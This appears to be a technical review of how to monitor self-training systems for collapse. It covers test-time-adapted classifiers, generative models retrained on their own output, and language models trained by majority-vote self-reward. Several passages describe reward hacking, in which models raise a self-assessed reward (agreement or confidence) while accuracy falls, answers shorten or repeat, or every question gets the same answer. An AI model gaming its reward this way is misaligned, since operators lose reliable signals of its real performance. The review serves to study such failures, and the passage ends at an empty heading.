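Suppose a fraction π of the tissue images is normal. The model correctly calls a fraction *a* of those "normal", and it also calls a fraction *b* of the tumours "normal". The share of "normal" among its predictions is

$$q = \pi a + (1-\pi)\,b.$$

Without labels, the operator observes *q* but not the three quantities that produce it. A perfect classifier labels 85% of images normal in a clinic where 85% of them are normal. A classifier that misses 70% of the tumours, but makes no other errors, also labels 85% of images normal in a clinic where half of them are. The histograms of predicted labels are identical, although the error is zero in the first clinic and 35% in the second.

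In one stream that Amar and Lindenbaum constructed, 50 of 1,000 classes supply 84% of the images. A perfect classifier's predictions on that stream would have a pooled entropy of 4.82 nats, equivalent to about 124 labels in equal use. They would look badly narrowed to anyone expecting all 1,000 labels in equal use.

They also measured the effect of treating such skew as a fault. Their method, SCALAR, adjusts recent pseudo-labels so that all classes appear about equally often, even though the classes in this stream are skewed. With large updates, it reduced the average error from 86.8% to 48.1%, because two of the three runs without it collapsed. With small updates, where adaptation was stable anyway, it raised the error from 47.5% to 49.1%. An operator would therefore want the correction only when adaptation is unstable, and there are three partial ways to tell whether it is.

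Lim and colleagues argue that ASR can cope with skewed data because its running average rises with the skew, so only a further increase looks abnormal. On a benchmark of 15 corruptions, ASR with ROID reached 49.1% accuracy when labels arrived in clumps and 49.5% when they were mixed. Clumping barely lowered accuracy, but this does not show that false alarms were rare, since unnecessary resets may have had little effect on accuracy.

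A moving baseline fails to detect a slow collapse. If concentration rises by *r* per update, the running average eventually trails it by *r*/(1 − μ). With μ at 0.995, a rise of 2 nats over 500 updates opens a gap of about 0.7 nats, which is easy to detect. The same rise over 50,000 updates opens a gap of 0.008 nats, far smaller than ordinary variation between batches. A threshold low enough to detect that gap will also trigger on noise, especially if it is checked after every batch, and a threshold high enough to avoid those false alarms will not trigger even as the model narrows to a few labels.

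*RDumb++* (2026), a later reset method, does include a margin. It measures how far the current prediction diverges from a historical reference and declares drift when this divergence is more than a set number of standard deviations from its own running mean. It can miss slow change in the same way if the reference and the mean shift along with the predictions. A switch from fog to frost, however, produces a large spike in the divergence whether or not the model handles frost well.

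**Stored examples.** Hwang and colleagues test the model on a bank of images, one for each label, to avoid depending on the mix of labels in the incoming stream. The bank starts with synthetic images, each optimised so that the original model assigns it the intended label. During deployment, a real image replaces the stored one for its predicted label if the prediction's entropy is low enough. Every 200 images, the current model classifies the whole bank again, and the detector computes the largest fraction that receives the same label. In a healthy model with *C* labels, this fraction should be close to 1/*C*. If it exceeds 0.25, the detector restores the model's original parameters and the synthetic images.

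The separation is wide on ImageNet. When the model started afresh for each corruption, the share never exceeded 0.037 and the detector never raised an alarm, even with images sorted by class. When the model adapted through all 15 corruptions in a row, the detector raised three to five alarms per run. With the ResNet, the median share at the alarm was 0.258, barely over the threshold, so a threshold of 0.1 would probably have given earlier alarms. It is hard to say whether it would also have given false alarms, because every long run had at least one reset, which leaves no healthy long run for comparison.

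With ten labels, the share moves in steps of 0.1. Healthy runs reached 0.2 and alarms came at 0.3, one step higher. On this benchmark, the detector also raised alarms in four of ten runs that covered one corruption at a time, when the images came in blocks of 1,000 from the same class. With two or three labels, the largest share is always at least a third, so the alarm would never stop.

The bank detector caught a failure that SAR's entropy alarm missed. On images with elastic distortion, SAR's accuracy was 13.9%, but its alarm did not trigger. Replacing that alarm with the bank detector led to one reset and raised accuracy to 20.5%. Over the full sequence of corruptions, SAR's own rule reset the model about 9,000 times per run and accuracy was 21.6%, while the bank detector reset it three times and accuracy was 38.5%. This second comparison somewhat overstates the detector's advantage, because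 SAR's resets in these runs returned the model to its already damaged state at the start of the current corruption, while the bank detector's resets restored the original parameters.

The bank's weakness is that the model selects its contents, so a confidently mislabelled image can enter and then count as a good example of the wrong label. Hwang and colleagues accept this, reasoning that as the model drifts, older entries will change to the labels it now favours and the share will rise. That works for labels the model has stopped using, but a label it still uses for the wrong images keeps getting new entries with the same mistake.

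The bank also can't reveal skew that is present before any update. The original model classifies the synthetic pictures as intended, so the share would be near 0.001 even while the model labels a quarter of the foggy photographs as geysers. OriTTA also trains on the stored images, pulling each toward a fixed point for its label, so the model may keep classifying them correctly while it gets worse on new inputs. SAR did not train on the bank, so its results don't have that problem.

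The third way to tell skewed data from a collapsing model is to run a frozen copy of the original model on the same images. If the data are skewed, both models should give skewed predictions and mostly agree. If the adapted model is collapsing, only its predictions should narrow. Lim and colleagues compute the fraction of each batch on which the two models choose different labels, but they use it to adjust ASR's settings, not as an alarm.

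The comparison can mislead badly when the frozen model is poor, as on the second hospital pair. The frozen model calls 85% of those images normal, but the correct share is 49.6%. A collapsed model that calls every image normal would disagree with the frozen model on 15% of the images, while a repaired model that predicts the correct share would disagree on at least 35.4%, more than twice as many. This happens because the skew precedes the collapse, so the frozen model has it too and never loses it.

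On CCC-Hard the frozen ResNet is right about 1.3% of the time, so distance from it means very little. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) proposes reducing the frozen model's influence when its predictions are uncertain, by multiplying that influence by one minus the ratio of the model's entropy to the maximum entropy. On CCC-Hard this cut the influence to about a quarter of its normal strength, which is still high for such an inaccurate model. The method also relies on the frozen model being uncertain when it is wrong, and it lost its advantage when the experimenters scrambled the reference model's labels to make it confident and wrong. In the hospital case, the entropy check would help only if the frozen model were uncertain about the tumours it labels normal.

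### When a false alarm does no harm

Lim and colleagues suggest instead that the ambiguity may not need resolving. A skewed batch produces a skewed update whatever the reason for the skew, so a reset may help even if the model was working properly. To test this, they set aside a batch with equally common labels and measured concentration on it whenever the alarm went off. High concentration on this balanced batch meant that the model itself was at fault. They then varied how high the concentration had to be before a reset went ahead. A strict threshold allowed only justified resets, but accuracy was better with a loose threshold, which also allowed false ones.

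This result comes from one ordering of one benchmark, with ROID as the adaptation method, and resets are not always so harmless. Lim and colleagues compared accuracy over the ten batches before and after each of ASR's resets. Accuracy fell in about 38% of cases, by an average of 2.5 percentage points. Full resets every 1,000 batches lowered accuracy about as often, but by an average of 11.6 points. Partial resets lose less accuracy because they keep much of what the model has learned.

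Two groups got opposite results when they added ASR to ROID with a vision transformer on CCC-Hard. Lim and colleagues found that ASR raised accuracy from 14.3% to 28.1%, while *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* reports that it lowered accuracy from 24.0% to 16.0%. The length of the streams may explain much of the difference. The second experiment used 50,000 images per stream, compared with 7.5 million in the original benchmark, and resetting to a poor starting model can only hurt a method that has not yet had time to collapse. In the other eight settings of that experiment, ASR improved on plain ROID.

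Even where false resets are harmless, that finding applies to alarms like ASR's, which trigger an automatic response. When accuracy did fall after a reset, it took 32 batches on average to recover, which at 64 images per batch and a loss of 2.5 points means about fifty extra mistakes. An alarm that takes a hospital's tissue classifier offline until a pathologist has checked it causes the same interruption whether or not anything was wrong, and no improved update makes up for that. The operator of such a system needs to know how often the alarm goes off when the model is working properly. The 38% figure doesn't measure this, because a reset can lower accuracy over the next ten batches and still prevent a later collapse.

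## Lost tails and shrinking diversity in generated data

An operator can track drift in an adapting classifier by counting how often it uses each label. A generative model has no fixed list of labels, so the operator has to decide what counts as a kind of output before counting how many kinds remain. The operator may also have only five or ten model generations in which to notice a problem.

### Why rare cases go first

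Suppose one category of output has a probability of 0.001, and the next training set consists of 1,000 outputs from the current model. The chance that this set contains no example of the category is

$$(1-0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

If a training sample contains no examples of a rare category, a new model fitted by counting categories gives that category a probability of zero. The model never generates an example, so no later training set contains one either. A category with a probability of 0.01 is much safer, since a sample of 1,000 misses it only about four times in 100,000.

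On average, sampling leaves the rare category's share at 0.1%, though the next training set may contain three examples of it, one or none. Once it has none, the category cannot return, so the chance that it has gone rises from 53% after two generations to 73% after five and 84% after ten. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) prove in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that a loop of this kind always ends with a single category. Unlike a model that only counts examples, a neural network can give some probability to things absent from its training data, so a loss need not be permanent. Neural networks also add errors of their own, which can offset the sampling error or compound it.

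The same thing happens to a continuous quantity. Take a model that is a single Gaussian curve, and refit it in each generation to *n* of its own samples. Maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, estimates the variance as the average squared distance from the sample mean. The sample lies a little closer to its own mean than to the true one, so the estimate is slightly too small on average:

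$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2] = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{t}\sigma_0^2.$$

With 100 samples, the model keeps on average 99% of its variance per generation, and about 37% remains after 100 generations.

Here too the tails, the rare cases far from the centre, shrink fastest. After ten generations the average variance is still 90% of the original. In a model with that variance, the share of outputs more than one original standard deviation from the model's mean falls from 31.7% to 29.3%. The share more than three original standard deviations away falls from 0.27% to 0.16%, a loss of about 40%.

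Single runs are much more erratic than the average. With 100 samples, chance alone changes the variance by about 14% per generation, so even a perfect measurement would show it rising in about 45% of generations. After 100 generations the median run has kept only about 13% of its variance, which is below the average because a few runs keep far more. An unbiased estimator raises that median to about 36%, and *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) also finds that removing such bias slows the loss. However, Shumailov and colleagues prove that with a fixed sample size the variance still goes to zero with probability one. Ott (2025) shows in *Context Collapse* that preventing this requires the sample size to grow faster than linearly with the generation number, unless each model also trains on all the earlier data.

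Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of the tails early collapse. In late collapse, the model bears little resemblance to the original data and often has very little variance left. Late collapse can come long after early collapse. A loop that starts with 1,000 equally common categories and draws 1,000 samples per generation loses about 370 categories at the first step but takes thousands of generations to get down to one. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the time to total collapse grows with the amount of data, and that at the scale of today's training sets it would take trillions of generations in this simple model. An operator who waits for late collapse may therefore never see it, even though the system loses rare cases from the start.

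### Ten generations of a small language model

For their language-model experiment, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had the model continue each block for another 64. The continuations formed an artificial dataset as large as the original, on which they fine-tuned the next generation. They ran each version of the experiment five times.

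The performance measure was perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between. Fine-tuning on the real articles reduced it from 115 to 34. Later generations trained without real text still learned part of the task but lost performance, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean a range of losses or a rise from 20 to 28. When every generation's training data included a random 10% of the original data, the degradation was minor.

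Scoring later outputs with the first model, the one trained on real text, gives a monitor more information. When Shumailov and colleagues did this, they found that a growing share of the text was very likely under the first model, as expected when tails are lost. But there was also a growing tail of text that the first model would never have produced. Given a passage about church architecture, the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Such nonsense adds to the overall spread of the outputs, so a measure of spread can stay high while errors replace genuine rare cases.

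Beam search, as well as sampling error, contributed to the loss of tails in Shumailov and colleagues' experiment. It follows the five most probable continuations at each step and therefore removes unlikely text by design. The experiment doesn't show how quickly tails would disappear without it. The researchers also tried penalising repeated phrases, in case repetition was causing the decline, and perplexity doubled compared with the original. An alarm that counts repetitions would have stopped firing in those runs even though the models were worse.

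### What the measures count

The most direct check on early collapse is rare-case coverage, which means listing rare categories and counting how many appear in a sample of outputs. A single category is not enough, since a healthy model leaves out one with probability 0.001 in 37% of samples of 1,000. A hundred such categories work much better, because a healthy model would produce about 63 of them, give or take five, and a model one generation into the counting loop would produce about 47. However, somebody has to know the rare cases in advance and recognise them reliably in the output, so the check cannot detect the loss of a category that nobody listed.

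Distinct-*n* measures diversity from the text alone, by dividing the number of different *n*-word sequences by the total number of *n*-word sequences. "The cat saw the cat" contains four two-word sequences, three of them different, so its distinct-2 is 0.75. Longer texts repeat more sequences and score lower, so comparisons require texts of equal length. The measure ignores meaning, so a model can score well by telling the same story in different words or by producing gibberish.

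Semantic spread is measured by using a separate network to turn each text into a vector that represents its meaning, then averaging the distance between pairs of vectors. Very different sets of texts can have almost the same average. A set of 100 stories that all lie 0.5 apart scores 0.50, while a set with 50 copies of one story and 50 of another, a distance of 1 apart, scores 0.505. In *PLDiv*, Ba and Mancenido (2026) object to pairwise and lexical measures on similar grounds, and propose tracking how neighbouring examples join into clusters as the distance allowed between them increases. Semantic spread is also a poor measure of tails, because a group that makes up 0.1% of the outputs appears in only about 0.2% of the pairs.

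For images, precision is the share of generated pictures that fall in the region occupied by real ones, and recall is the share of real pictures that fall in the region occupied by generated ones. Low precision indicates poor quality, and low recall indicates missing variety. Every real picture counts equally, so losing a type that makes up 0.1% of them lowers recall by at most about 0.1 percentage points. The most common single score, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares the mean and covariance of image features in the two sets. It reflects both quality and variety, and lower is better.

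A score that combines quality and variety can improve even as variety falls. *Diagnosing Diversity Collapse and Validating Mask-Conditioned Diffusion for Labeled Microtubule Microscopy* (2026) followed an image generator through one training run. Late in the run, its pictures became more realistic and a version of FID improved, but the pictures also grew more alike, so the final checkpoint was the wrong one to keep. The model was not training on its own output, but the same scores would be just as misleading if it were. A failing model can also produce good pictures by memorising its training images. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) finds that image models retrained on their own pictures move from generating new images to reproducing training images, and copies of good images would have high precision.

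### Which measure moves first?

*The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (Guo, Shang and colleagues, 2023) has the most useful record of several measures over the same generations. The researchers fine-tuned OPT-350M, a somewhat larger version of the model above, to write news summaries, scientific abstracts and stories. They trained the first generation on human text. For each of the next five, they started again from the original OPT-350M and trained it only on the previous generation's output.

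The table gives the first generation in which each measure fell below its value in generation 1. Self-BLEU measures how much the wording of each sentence overlaps with the others, so one minus Self-BLEU measures variety. Syntactic spread compares the grammatical structures of sentences.

| Measure | News summaries | Abstracts | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One minus Self-BLEU | 2 | 2 | 2 |
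| Syntactic spread | 5 | Never | 2 |
| Semantic spread | 3 | 2 | Never |

Guo and colleagues found that variety of wording fell as soon as a model trained on generated text, while semantic spread barely changed. For news summaries, semantic spread was 46.6% in both human text and generation 6, but distinct-3, the share of three-word sequences that are unique, dropped from 81.1% to 49.2%. They conclude that synthetic training affects the form of texts more than their content, though they also found that sentences fitted together less well in later generations, which average pairwise distance doesn't measure either.

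The sizes of the changes make this look less like a ready-made alarm. Distinct-3 for stories fell only from 44.2% in generation 1 to 43.1% in generation 2, and with one chain of models per task, there is no way to tell how much it would vary by chance. It had already fallen from 70.6% in the human stories to 44.2% in generation 1, before any model had trained on generated text, and that drop was almost five times the decline over the next five generations combined. The largest drop came at this point in all three tasks, so an operator who used human text as the baseline would get an alarm before the loop had begun.

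Perplexity changed earliest and most, falling as it normally does when a model improves. Guo and colleagues used it to check that the models fitted their training data. For stories, it fell from 14.1 to 4.4 in generation 2. Generated text is more predictable than human text, so a model trained on it will look better by this measure.

Variations on the story experiment tested two ordinary precautions. Discarding the 20% of generated stories that a language-quality classifier rated lowest made diversity fall faster, presumably because such filters rate conventional sentences higher. Mixing in unused human stories each generation slowed the fall only slightly. By contrast, Shumailov and colleagues found that a 10% share of real data was enough to keep perplexity nearly stable. The tasks and models differ, but a remedy that keeps perplexity stable may still let diversity fall.

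In the best-known experiments on images, Alemohammad and colleagues found that both precision and recall declined over the generations. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) summarises their three designs: training only on generated images, adding generated images to a fixed set of real ones, and bringing in new real images each time. Only the last avoided degradation. Schaeffer and colleagues recount that when a face generator trained on a growing mixture of real and generated pictures, FID doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off.

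A system's outputs can become less varied in kind while their wording stays as varied as before. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) followed an AI agent that repeatedly edits machine-learning code in search of improvements. Surface diversity stayed between 0.66 and 0.68 throughout, but the entropy of the kinds of edit fell from 1.76 nats at step 30 to 1.18 at step 300, equivalent to going from 5.8 equally common kinds to 3.3. Entropy was the better signal, but it gave little warning because a separate measure of the agent's faithfulness worsened at almost the same time.

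None of these experiments set an error tolerance and then measured how much warning each signal gave before the error exceeded it. They show only the order of events, which differs between tasks.

### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Some concern the average error on real data, which may rise slightly, rise catastrophically or grow without limit. Others concern changes in the output, such as vanishing variance, missing tails, merged categories or invented content. One concerns how much a model gains from additional data.

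Whether the Gaussian loop collapses depends on the definition of collapse. Shumailov and colleagues prove that its variance goes to zero and that its expected distance from the original data grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues show that the distance grows because the mean wanders at random, not because the variance vanishes. Ott then proves that the distance settles at a finite value in almost every individual run, although the average can still grow because a few runs wander very far. There was a similar disagreement about the face generator. Alemohammad and colleagues saw collapse because FID got worse, while a later group saw none because FID stopped getting worse.

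The more serious objection is that the most severe forecasts rest on experiments in which each generation trains only on the output of the last, as if everyone deleted all earlier data whenever a new model appeared. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that generated text instead accumulates alongside human text. When models train on all the data so far, theory and experiments indicate that average error stays bounded, even if the human share keeps shrinking. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) describes the same pattern for images, with quality levelling off no higher than that of the first generation.

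This is a good argument against forecasts that models will become useless, but it is much less reassuring about tails. The results on accumulating data concern average error, which rare cases barely affect. If the loss on a category with a probability of 0.001 rises from 3 nats to 10, the average rises by 0.007 nats. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves expect real tail data to disappear, and say it is unclear how much will be lost or how fast.

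An alarm for "collapse" needs to specify which change it detects, because a loop can pass a test of average error while failing one of coverage. The operator also has to record how much real data goes into each generation and whether earlier data stays in the training set, because the same drop in distinct-*n* suggests continuing decline if each generation replaces the data but may be the approach to a plateau if the data accumulate.

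The share of generated data is a poor substitute for these measurements. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 language models, each for a single generation. At the larger data sizes, models trained on one third rephrased web pages and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. But models trained on a mixture containing two thirds textbook-style text, written from scratch, did worse than those trained on web text. Ordinary web text covered the widest range of words but did not give the best results, so average performance can improve while coverage falls.

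### Low diversity without a loop

Language models can produce very little variety even without generations of training on their own output. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 language models to name one item from each of 95 categories, such as a tree or a tool, and also to pick any word. Most models answered each request eight times. "Oak" made up 95% of the tree answers. When asked for any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

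People's answers are more varied than the models'. In an older survey of American students, 31% gave "oak" as their first tree. Across the 20 categories that the survey and the census share, the most common answer accounted for 36% of people's first responses and 69% of the models' answers. Even fairly common human answers are rare among the models. Of the students, 14% named an orange as their first fruit, compared with 3 of 828 answers from the models. With the students as the baseline, nearly all these models would appear to be far into a collapse.

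Parikh traced much of the narrowing to post-training, the stage that turns a model that continues text into an assistant. In published checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, the entropy of answers fell from 3.19 bits to 1.35 during supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from example conversations, then only to 1.09 over the next two stages. Part of the drop reflects learning to answer the question at all. Before post-training, the model already ranked the answer most popular among the 105 models first, out of about six leading candidates, in 68% of categories.

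Later training can also restore variety. Of two DeepSeek models trained from the same base model, one gave eight identical answers in 35 of 96 categories, while the other did so in only seven. Settings at the time of use also affect variety. Among 25 models with an optional reasoning mode, 22 gave more conventional answers with it switched on, although the weights were the same. Changing that setting could therefore trigger a diversity alarm or prevent one from triggering.

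Low diversity neither proves nor rules out a feedback loop. Post-training data often contains text written by other models. OLMo never produced "serendipity" before fine-tuning and produced it 14% of the time afterwards. Parikh found that a synthetic random-word tool in the fine-tuning data returned "serendipity" more often than any other word, but treats the link as a correlation.

A change in a model's diversity is better evidence of drift than low diversity alone, provided the change exceeds ordinary variation. Parikh repeated 31 of the questions after about three months with 41 models that were still available. The pooled answers from the two rounds diverged by 0.031 bits per category on a standard measure, compared with 0.028 between random halves of the same answers, so there was no sign of drift. Few diversity monitors include such an estimate of noise.

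A monitor also needs to compare models with each other. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) analyses groups of models that train on one another's output and shows that doing so makes the models more alike. Each model's output might stay reasonably varied while the differences between models disappear, and a measure computed for one model at a time would not detect that loss.

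### Traffic lights without numbers

Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, propose a monitoring scheme that combines many of these measures. In each round, the operator tracks the coverage of rare cases, diversity measures such as distinct-*n* and recall, and how quickly the model improves with more data or computation. Each metric has green, amber and red ranges. An amber reading puts training into a guarded mode, and a red reading starts a sequence of repairs: reducing the share of generated data, sampling outputs with more variety, adding human data, and returning to the last stable checkpoint.

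The signals are sensible, particularly the separate measure of rare cases. Xie and Hu suggest simple statistics, "for example z scores or bootstrap intervals", but give no values for the boundaries between the colours. They also report no experiment that tests the scheme, so readers cannot assess its warning time or false-alarm rate.

Filling in the numbers would be difficult. A z-score divides a change by its usual size in healthy rounds, which is hard to estimate because a generative loop may have only a few rounds in total. A bootstrap interval avoids this problem by resampling the outputs, but it reflects only sampling error, so with enough outputs any real change turns red, however harmless. In the story experiment of Guo and colleagues, distinct-3 might well turn red in generation 2 while semantic spread stayed green to the end, and the scheme has no rule for such a conflict. One of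 the repairs, sampling more randomly, raises distinct-*n* directly, so the light can return to green even though the model hasn't changed.

Mullett (2026), in *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control*, tested warning signs of this type at a fixed false-alarm rate, using a simulated film recommender rather than a text or image generator. The simulation replayed the ratings of 40,339 users, of whom 35,584 reached a state defined as collapse. Mullett accepted a detector only if it raised false alarms for between 3% and 7% of the users who did not collapse. None of the 105 configurations of standard detectors qualified. The closest one raised false alarms for 1.4% of those users and detected 11% of the collapses. Mullett's own detector, which required three signals to become extreme at the same time, never raised an alarm.

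A detector that missed that range could still be useful, since a different threshold might have fallen inside it. The small size of the effect is more discouraging, because diversity before a collapse was only 0.17 standard deviations lower than among stable users. If the values follow a bell curve in both groups, a threshold that gives false alarms for 5% of stable users would catch about 7% of those heading for collapse. Mullett also read values off the published curves of Shumailov and colleagues and found that the values moved in the expected direction, but did not measure false alarms there.

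## Language models that reward their own agreement

Language models can also learn from their own output within a single training run, so an operator can watch hundreds of updates instead of a handful of generations. In majority-vote training, the model answers each problem several times, and the training procedure, which isn't given the true answer, treats the most common one as correct. Samples that end in that answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The update makes the rewarded samples more likely.

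Suppose a model attempts a maths problem eight times and answers 12 five times, 15 twice and 14 once. The five samples that end in 12, the most common answer, earn the reward, even if the right answer is 14. The average, 5/8, is the self-assessed reward for this problem, and it measures only how far the samples agree. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could earn the full reward by answering "0" to every problem.

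### Early gains, then a fall

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on about 17,000 maths problems, with 64 problems per step and eight samples per problem. The model earned reward when its answer matched the majority vote among its own samples. A second copy was trained on the true answers. Early on, the majority-vote model matched or beat that copy on three sets of competition problems. Later, its self-assessed reward kept rising while its benchmark scores fell. Its reward accuracy, the share of samples whose reward matches the one the true answer would have given, also fell.

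The researchers then looked for settings that would prevent the collapse. When they split each batch into single-problem updates, the model collapsed within 20 steps. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples per problem and within 220 with 16, but stayed stable for a full pass through the data with eight or fewer. A penalty for moving away from the starting model delayed collapse by about 40 steps. The most stable combination they found still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes. The same model on the same problems can therefore last 20 steps or 1,000 depending on the settings, so the time to collapse in one configuration is a poor guide to the time in another.

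*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern on science problems. Majority voting improved Qwen2.5-3B for a while, but the model collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. In these experiments, only models with extra mathematical pre-training improved under majority voting. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a related reward, in which the model answers questions about its own solutions, failed in the same way. Accuracy dropped sharply late in training while the reward kept rising. Supplying true answers for 1% of the prompts prevented this.

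### Why wrong votes do little harm at first

Majority voting rewards every popular mistake, yet it works early on. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this early success by looking at whole batches instead of single problems. Each update adds up the gradients from every problem in the batch, and a problem's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. If wrong votes push the parameters in unrelated directions, those pushes largely cancel, while the useful part of the signal adds up.

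They tested this by corrupting the true rewards for a fixed set of samples and measuring how well the expected update still lined up with the correct one. On their scale, 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. Flipping 20% of the rewards at random gave 1.01, which is 1 within sampling error. Flipping the same share by a rule that penalised long correct answers and rewarded short wrong ones gave 0.29. Flipping 31% by this rule gave −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction. Majority voting scored 1.00 on the same samples. An audit that only counted wrong rewards would not distinguish the harmless corruption from the harmful one.

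Wilson and colleagues also followed two short training runs of a larger model, Qwen3-4B-Base, one with majority voting and one with true answers. The results are awkward for several obvious alarms:

- The agreement among samples rose almost as fast in the true-answer run as in the majority-vote run, so a rising self-assessed reward is normal.
- The gap between agreement and accuracy did separate the runs. It grew from 0.09 to 0.15 under majority voting and stayed at 0.09 to 0.10 with true answers, but nobody can compute it without labels.
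- Entropy rose sharply in the majority-vote run after step 15. In the Qwen3-1.7B run it had fallen faster than in training on true answers, so an alarm for falling entropy would have stayed silent in one of the two.

In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, the share of answers that the grading program could read fell from 84% at step 8 to 75% at step 20, while the accuracy of the majority answer stayed flat. A monitor can count unreadable answers without labels, so a rise in them might be a useful early warning, but training ended too early to show whether a collapse followed.

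They also found that the errors from successive steps were weakly correlated, so their sum grew slightly faster than it would have if each had pointed in a random direction. The effect is small over the nine steps they measured, but a feedback loop could amplify the component that the errors share.

### What changed as the models failed

The warning sign depends on the reward. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* compares majority voting with four rewards based on the model's confidence in its own text. Majority voting degraded gradually and did not collapse within one pass. Self-certainty, which rewards next-word predictions that are far from an even spread, did not collapse in that time either. Rewarding the probability of the entire answer made answers very short, because each extra token multiplies that probability by a factor below one. Rewarding low average entropy per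 token led to repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict. Entropy fell in both failures, so it did not show whether the model was cutting its reasoning short or padding it.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that learned to write programs. The study used four confidence rewards, not majority voting, and compared them with a reward from real software tests. Entropy in the table is the average negative log-probability of the tokens the model generated.

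| Signal | Early in training | Step 100, confidence rewards | Step 100, test-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 7,300 | 731–1,049 | 5,300 |
| Entropy | 1.05 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.92 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017–0.030 | 0.002 |

By step 100, any of these measurements would separate the failing runs from the healthy one. But accuracy had peaked at step 30 with one confidence reward and step 50 with another, so a comparison made at least 50 steps later can't show how early the measurements would have given warning. Answers also became more than a quarter shorter in the healthy run, so an alarm for shorter answers would need a generous margin. It might also need an upper limit on length, because low-entropy rewards shortened answers in these programming runs but encouraged the model to pad its answers with repetition in the maths runs.

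*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that the number of turns an agent trained by reinforcement learning took per task rose past about 1.5 times its usual level some fifteen steps before the reward collapsed. The threshold is a rule of thumb, and the fifteen-step warning does not carry over to majority voting, where the reward never collapses. An operator using majority voting would have to measure how long before a drop in accuracy the warning appears, which requires labels at least while setting up the alarm.

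Variety among a model's answers is a poor signal of drift. Rahman and colleagues used another language model to group answers by their reasoning. They found that Llama models kept more variety than Qwen models during training on true answers but generalised worse. Many of Llama's varied solutions did not support their final answers, and its advantage in variety disappeared when they counted only solutions whose reasoning justified the answer. Variety among justified solutions is a better signal, though it depends on the second model's judgement of what counts as a justification.

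### A collapse measure that needs the answers

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* proposes comparing models before an expensive training run by their Model Collapse Step, the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Seven models collapsed between steps 14 and 195 under settings chosen to speed up collapse. Models that took longer to collapse also gained more from later training on true answers. The test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than training all seven models on true answers.

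The paper lists the measure as requiring no true labels. Training doesn't require them because it uses only votes, but calculating reward accuracy means comparing each sample's reward with the reward based on the true answer. Without true answers, an operator can't tell when reward accuracy has fallen below 1%. The operator could watch for complete agreement instead, but the small training sets below show that a model can reach complete agreement and remain healthy.

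The 1% mark also comes at a very late stage. In the example with eight samples, where the right answer was 14, the majority is wrong but reward accuracy is still 25%, because the two samples that answered 15 deserved no reward and received none. Reward accuracy approaches zero only when nearly every majority vote is wrong and almost no samples give a different wrong answer. On multiple-choice questions, a model could collapse completely without reaching the 1% mark. If four options are equally often correct, a model that always answers "A" has a reward accuracy of 25%. The paper nevertheless recommends the measure for multiple-choice questions, on the grounds that random guessing cannot inflate it.

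Entropy at the start of training does not replace the measure either. In two model families, the base model began with higher entropy than its fine-tuned version but collapsed sooner. The researchers conclude that entropy results from the process and is not enough to predict the outcome.

### Stable with 128 problems, unstable with 512

The number of training problems mattered more than most of the settings. The same researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets for 600 steps each, with 32 problems per step. Runs on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs on 512 or more showed the familiar pattern of rising self-assessed reward and falling accuracy. The 512-problem runs collapsed with all three random seeds tested, and none of the 32-problem runs did.

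With 32 problems, the model was trained on each one 600 times and soon agreed with itself almost completely, but it remained accurate. This is hard to reconcile with the prediction by Wilson and colleagues that errors should accumulate when a model revisits the same prompts. The researchers suggest that the model memorises a few answers without changing its general behaviour. To support this, they measured its divergence from the original model, defined as the average log-ratio between the probabilities that the trained and original models give to the trained model's answers. After 600 steps, the divergence was 0.057 for 32 problems and about twice that for 512.

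Computing this divergence requires only a frozen reference model, so it might serve as an alarm that needs no labels. But the divergence differs only by a factor of two between a run that never fails and one that always does, which makes it hard to set a threshold, especially since each run was measured on its own training problems.

In a harsher test, the model trained on 32 problems for which its majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps, every majority vote was still wrong, but scores on two other benchmarks had improved. An audit of only the training problems would have shown total failure. Reward accuracy would also have approached zero as the votes converged, so the Model Collapse Step could have indicated a collapse while the model was improving on other problems.

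### A race between two processes

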